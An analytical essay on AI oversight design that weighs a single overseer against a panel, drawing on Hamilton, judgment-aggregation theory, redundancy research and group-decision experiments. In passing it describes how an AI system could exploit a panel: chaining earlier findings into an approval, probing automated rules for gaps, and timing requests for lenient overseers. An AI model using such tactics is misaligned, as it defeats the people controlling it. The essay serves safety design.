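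For now, AI researchers have leverage when they refuse to cooperate, because they are expensive to replace and their employers have to listen. Forethought proposes that employees of AI companies use this leverage by pledging individually to boycott certain uses of their work. They may lose it once AI research is automated. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, though he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Researchers who want overseers to have real power would have to build that power into contracts, hardware and the AI systems themselves before their employers can manage without them.

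## What does shared authority cost compared with a single overseer?

Hardware, contracts and loyal staff can make a refusal binding whether it comes from a panel or from one person. A single overseer also needs no meetings, never faces a deadlock and can't shift blame to colleagues. The company in the running example could save four salaries and avoid many arguments by keeping its one official, so the panel has to be safer by enough to justify the added expense and disagreement.

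### Hamilton's argument for one executive

The classic case for putting one person in charge is *The Federalist 70* (Hamilton, 1788), which defended the proposed US constitution's plan for a single president whom no council could overrule. Hamilton argued that one person acts more quickly, decisively and secretly than a group, and that each added member weakens these qualities. He added that colleagues of equal rank tend to become rivals. People often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and if they were consulted and then ignored, they feel bound in honour to see it fail.

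Much of this applies poorly to overseers, because they mostly check other people's plans. Hamilton thought that quick decisions in a legislature do more harm than good, since disagreement makes members think harder and restrains the majority. Approving an AI system's plan is closer to passing a law than to commanding an army. His argument for a single decision-maker applies when an overseer has to act, for instance to halt a system during an attack. It also supports letting one manager carry out a plan after the panel has approved it.

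Hamilton gave even more weight to the difficulty of assigning blame. When several people share a decision, each can accuse the others until the public gives up trying to find out who was responsible. A governor can always say that the council overruled him. New York's governor shared power with a council only over appointments, and Hamilton reported that the two blamed each other for scandalous ones.

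Keeping a sealed record of each overseer's vote for auditors would prevent some of this blame-shifting. A single amplified overseer could also deflect blame, by saying that two hundred AI assistants had checked the plan and found nothing wrong. Hamilton's case for a single executive also relied on the public to remove or punish a bad one. Doing so would help little after an irreversible disaster, and an amplified overseer may be hard to remove.

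Hamilton's hardest objection to answer is that a small group can be more dangerous than one person. Its members have more influence together than any one of them would alone, and people watch a single ruler more closely. His example was the decemvirs, ten men who held power together in ancient Rome and abused it. He argued that a group protects the public only if it has too many members to conspire easily, and he thought a council of six to twelve was too small.

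A panel of five is smaller than the councils Hamilton feared. Choosing members from groups that distrust one another would make a conspiracy harder, but he would probably reply that an artful leader could still unite them. A lone overseer, however, needs no accomplices. Close public attention would not do much to prevent abuse, because few outsiders could judge what an amplified overseer had approved. Colleagues who read the same plans are more likely to notice it. Hamilton's objection is strongest against panels with broad powers, because members who can only approve or block plans have less to gain from conspiring.

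### Could careful selection make one person safe enough?

An AI company has an argument for a single overseer that Hamilton did not have. The company could put all its effort into choosing and studying one person. Auditors could spend years recording how that person judges ordinary cases, and might come to know them well enough to notice a small change. If the company had five overseers, each would get a fifth of the attention.

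The earlier figures show how much this extra study would have to achieve. If each member of a panel of five has an independent 10% chance of drifting, a lone overseer would need to be about 12 times less likely to drift than a member to be as safe as the panel. If a single influence also makes everyone drift in 2% of cases, the lone overseer would need to be only four times less likely to drift than a member.

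Suppose instead that less thorough vetting doubles each panel member's chance of drifting to 20%, while a well-studied single overseer stays at 10%. If members drift independently, the panel fails 5.8% of the time, so it is still safer. It loses its advantage when each member's chance reaches about 25%.

Nobody knows whether careful study could make a person even four times safer. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, selecting honest leaders would not have prevented the effect of power. Detailed knowledge of one overseer would also help a manipulator, who would only need to find arguments that work on that person. The case for one overseer is therefore strongest when the alternative is a panel of similar people with the same assistants.

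### A plan that only one member understands

A single overseer can follow a coherent plan over many decisions. Christiano noted that a group may lose this ability even if every vote goes well.

Suppose the move to the new data centre takes twelve monthly stages. Ana, Ben and Carl each have a complete plan in mind, and each proposes a first stage that makes sense only as part of that plan. The panel picks Ana's. From then on the panel depends on her, because only she knows why the backups have to move before the access controls. If she drifts in the fifth month, Ben and Carl can't tell whether her next odd request is sabotage or part of the original design. They can still outvote her and stop the move, but they may not be able to finish it without her.

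If Ana has a 10% chance of drifting during the year, the panel has a 10% chance of losing its plan, which is no better than with one overseer. Choosing the best-looking proposal each month doesn't solve this either, because the panel might take its first stage from Ana, its second from Ben and its third from Carl, and end up with a sequence that nobody designed.

Christiano concluded that the members must be able to build a shared version of any understanding that one of them could develop privately, so that the others can continue if one fails. It would also be enough for two members to share the plan, if the third could judge which of them had failed when they later disagreed.

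Deliberation already leaves the overseers less time to think, and building this shared version leaves them even less. A plan that three people can share may also be worse than the best plan one of them could devise. Emulated overseers might have less trouble if they were copies of one person, but then they would share that person's mistakes.

A lone overseer avoids these drawbacks only while nothing goes wrong. If that person falls ill or the company has to dismiss them, nobody else can continue the plan. A careful company would have the overseer write the plan down and teach it to a deputy, which would take much of the time that sharing authority does.

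### When votes on the reasons contradict the vote on the decision

A panel can also contradict itself even when every member is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with three judges who must decide whether someone broke a valid contract. The same could happen on an oversight panel whose members agree that the AI system should move only if the new site is secure and the monitoring will work there.

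| | Is the site secure? | Will monitoring work? | Approve the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel blocks the move if it votes on the decision, but approves it if it votes on the two conditions and follows the results. With three conditions, voting this way can even approve a plan that all three overseers think the panel should refuse. If Ana, Ben and Carl each doubt a different condition, every condition still gets two votes out of three.

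List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's views are complete and consistent if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal influence and treats every question in the same way. One overseer with sole authority avoids the problem because nobody else's view counts. A panel can avoid it by giving priority to either the conditions or the decision, but it will then sometimes ignore a majority on the other.

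Whether overseers vote on each condition or on the final decision affects safety. Suppose a plan should be approved only if it meets two conditions, and each of three overseers judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions wrongly blocks the plan 5.5% of the time, and voting on the decision does so 9.5% of the time. If one condition fails, voting on the conditions wrongly approves the plan 2.7% of the time, and voting on the decision does so 2.3% of the time. Voting on the decision is slightly safer but blocks considerably more good plans. If half of all plans have one unmet condition and the rest have none, voting on the decision is better only when a wrongful approval is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful block.

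Shared authority is easy to justify for irreversible actions. But engineers might learn that the panel thinks their plan meets both conditions for approval and still refuses it, which doesn't tell them what to fix. The overseers should publish their individual reasons so that the engineers can see that two members have different objections.

An AI system could also exploit the inconsistency. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI system might similarly ask the panel in January whether the site is secure and in June whether monitoring works, then cite both answers in September as a reason to approve the move. The panel can protect itself by ruling in advance that earlier findings don't commit it to a later approval.

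### Can adding overseers make a panel less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He worried about common-cause failures, about guards working less carefully if they expected others to do the job, and about people taking more risks if they felt well protected.

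#### Working less because others are watching

Unlike spare engines, guards know about one another. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes everyone 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. He compared it with cases where each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level, so it never reaches zero. If the guards act independently and one effective guard is enough, the chance of stopping an attack is as follows:

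| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought Sagan's version was the least plausible, because many sites use large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse. He also pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect is. Extra colleagues might even help. Guards at some nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an overseer might find it easier to refuse a powerful chief executive if four fellow overseers were present.

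A 1968 psychology experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané shows that shirking can cancel out the benefit of having more people. Students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

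If real bystanders had behaved this way independently, the chance that at least one would help would have been about 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra people would have added almost nothing. But only 13 students took part in the condition with four other listeners, and a sudden emergency is very different from reading a plan.

Research on inspection is closer to an overseer's job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people who check images one after another, reviews earlier findings that people are more likely to slack when their partner performs well. Some experiments found no slacking with a moderately reliable partner, and people may work harder to make up for a poor one. Slacking is therefore a particular risk for a panel of excellent overseers, each with a large staff, because they have good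 reason to trust one another.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem and thinks fewer would have had a better chance of catching the error. The crash doesn't prove this, since the flaw may have been hard to see, or the reviewers may all have relied on the same drawings.

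Shirking matters more under majority rule than in the guard example, because one alert member can't block a plan. If sharing the work raised each overseer's error rate from 10% to about 25%, a panel of five would be no better than one careful overseer. The company could reduce this risk by making overseers record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and by planting flaws as tests and scoring each member separately. It could also make named members responsible for particular parts of the plan.

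#### Taking risks because a backup exists

Sagan called the other effect overcompensation. His best-known example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster had two rubber seals, so that the second could hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer worried that cold weather would keep the first seal from working. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold weakened both seals.

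Other explanations are that officials were under pressure to launch, or that NASA had gradually come to treat abnormal results as acceptable. They could all be partly right, but the managers' reversal shows how people can accept a risk because there is a backup, when they would have rejected it with the main safeguard alone. On an oversight panel, engineers might submit riskier plans because they expect five overseers to check them, and the overseers might approve those plans because they expect a monitoring system to catch anything that goes wrong.

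How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond. At the earlier failure rates, engineers would have to submit 4 to 12 times as many dangerous plans before a panel of five let through more of them than a lone overseer would. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's effects in *How a System Backfires* and found that overcompensation did not by itself make security worse as a site added guards, though it did leave the system more exposed to common-cause failures, which in the simulation included guards secretly working for attackers. Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan overstated the dangers. Sagan's argument is a good reason to measure whether plans become riskier after a company creates a panel, but it doesn't show that the panel would do more harm than good.

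### Do groups need more time to decide?

As vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates by committee, the economist Alan Blinder came to think that committees were slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, working paper 2000, journal article 2005) tested this impression in two experiments. Each used 20 groups of five students, mostly from Princeton, who played the same game alone and together.

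In one game, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue. At a random point, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and players had to say which colour it was. They started with 40 points and earned another 60 for a correct answer. They lost one point for each draw between the change and their answer, whether they answered early or late.

In the other game, players set interest rates in a simulated economy, trying to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2% over 20 quarters. A lasting change in government spending would push the economy away from these targets, and players had to spot the change among random fluctuations and respond.

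| | Playing alone | Playing as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Average delay in the urn game | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws |
| First changed interest rates in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Average delay in the economy game | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |
| Average score in the economy game | 85.3 | 88.3 |

Groups made fewer mistakes in both games, and chance could explain the differences in speed. Groups that needed unanimity were about as accurate as those that needed a majority, and generally no slower. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually joined them immediately. That saved time, but on an oversight panel, members who did this might be dropping doubts they should have pressed.

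These results measure delay by how much data players saw before acting, not by elapsed time. Blinder and Morgan did not time the urn game but were quite sure that groups took longer. An extra hour of discussion hardly matters for a central bank, but it could matter more than anything else for an overseer watching an AI system copy files to an unknown server.

The gain in accuracy was also smaller than the jury theorem would predict for independent voters. If five people each choose the wrong colour 15.7% of the time, their majority should be wrong only about 3% of the time, but the groups were wrong 10.7% of the time. One likely reason is that everyone in a group saw the same draws, so an unlucky run could mislead them all. Practice also explained some of the groups' advantage over individuals. Groups were right 5 percentage points more often overall, but only 2.9 points more often after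 excluding the first ten rounds of each kind of play.

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the economy game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1, again with no difference in delay. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. In about half the sessions, the student with the best individual score became the group's leader, who announced its decisions, broke ties and earned double. These leaders had averaged 10.8 points more than the others when playing alone, but groups with leaders did no better than groups without them. This gives little support to the idea that a panel needs a strong chair.

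The students are weak stand-ins for amplified overseers. They all wanted the same score, so the experiments provide evidence about honest mistakes but not about drift, bribery or sabotage. The students could also see how well they were doing and easily change a wrong interest rate. At Berkeley, weaker players gained more from joining a group, which suggests that overseers who are already excellent might gain less. The results do support the modest conclusion that groups can make fewer honest mistakes than their members without waiting for more evidence before acting.

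### When AI systems act faster than people can meet

A lone overseer can be slow to respond to an urgent call, because one person can be asleep or on a plane. Suppose each overseer independently has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. The company can then reach a lone overseer 80% of the time and at least three of five overseers 94% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of answering, those figures fall to 30% and 16%. A panel whose members are usually reachable can therefore assemble a majority more reliably than one person can answer, although the panel then needs more time to confer.

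Emulated overseers could talk much faster. At a thousand times human speed, an hour's meeting would take 3.6 seconds. Human overseers need other arrangements.

The overseers could agree on rules in advance and have software apply them. For example, the AI system might be free to move work between approved servers, while the software automatically refused any request from the system to expand its own permissions until the panel had voted. The overseers could then take time to debate the rules without slowing their enforcement. But rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw, an AI system can search for gaps, and software will apply a mistaken rule thousands of times. If no rule fits, the system should stop and wait wherever stopping is safe.

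For urgent requests outside the rules, the company could keep three overseers on duty at all times, drawn from a pool of fifteen. Two of the three could approve a temporary measure. At the rate of drift given earlier, a panel of three is about three times as likely to fail as the usual panel of five, so it should approve only steps that engineers can reverse. Its approvals could expire after a day unless a full panel confirmed them. The company should assign shifts at random and keep them secret from the AI system, which might otherwise submit its worst requests when the most lenient overseers are on duty.

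When even two people can't respond in time, any overseer could order a one-day emergency stop. This keeps the best part of Hamilton's argument without giving one person lasting control. He noted that Rome often turned to a dictator in emergencies, but the office traditionally lasted no more than six months. The full panel should later review every stop and all of the duty panel's decisions. This review would discourage misuse but couldn't undo a disaster.

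Oversight can fail for reasons other than slow decisions. OpenAI's staff had at least a week's warning before the Hugging Face break-in, so a panel that could meet within a day would have had time to stop the test if someone had told it about the warning.

### Rivals with a single decision-maker

A company or country that shares authority may compete with one whose leader needs nobody's consent. If a panel took two days longer than one person over each of 20 major decisions a year, and all work stopped while it deliberated, the organization would lose 40 more days a year. It would lose far fewer if the panel reviewed the next stage of a project while engineers were still working on the current one. A lone overseer also needs time to investigate, so sharing authority causes only part of the total delay from oversight.

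But even a small delay could be dangerous if a reckless rival is close behind. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster with one overseer and a 2.5% chance with a panel. If the rival finishes first, the chance of disaster is 50%. With one overseer, the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first, which makes the total risk 18%. If the panel caused no delay, the total would be 12%. The panel is safer unless its delays raise the rival's chance of finishing first above about 33%.

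These invented numbers illustrate what the two sides have to argue about. A single overseer looks better if the race is very close, the rival is much more dangerous and a panel adds little safety. This case for a single overseer is easy to abuse, because any company can call its rivals reckless, and leaders who dislike being overruled have a reason to believe it. A panel should therefore hear the evidence about rivals itself instead of accepting an executive's word that there is no time for a vote.

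Delay can also tempt a company's staff to bypass the panel. Norman observes that dedicated workers defeat safety measures that get in their way, such as by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. Engineers racing a competitor might split one dangerous request into ten that look routine. The company could set deadlines for the panel's answers and give it enough staff to meet them, but a missed deadline should not count as approval of anything irreversible.

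Rivals could reduce the pressure to act quickly by agreeing on a minimum review period before certain dangerous steps. Each would give up the advantage of acting first in exchange for the same restraint from the others. They would need inspectors to check that everyone was waiting. A leader who answers to nobody could break the agreement more easily than one who needs three other people's votes.
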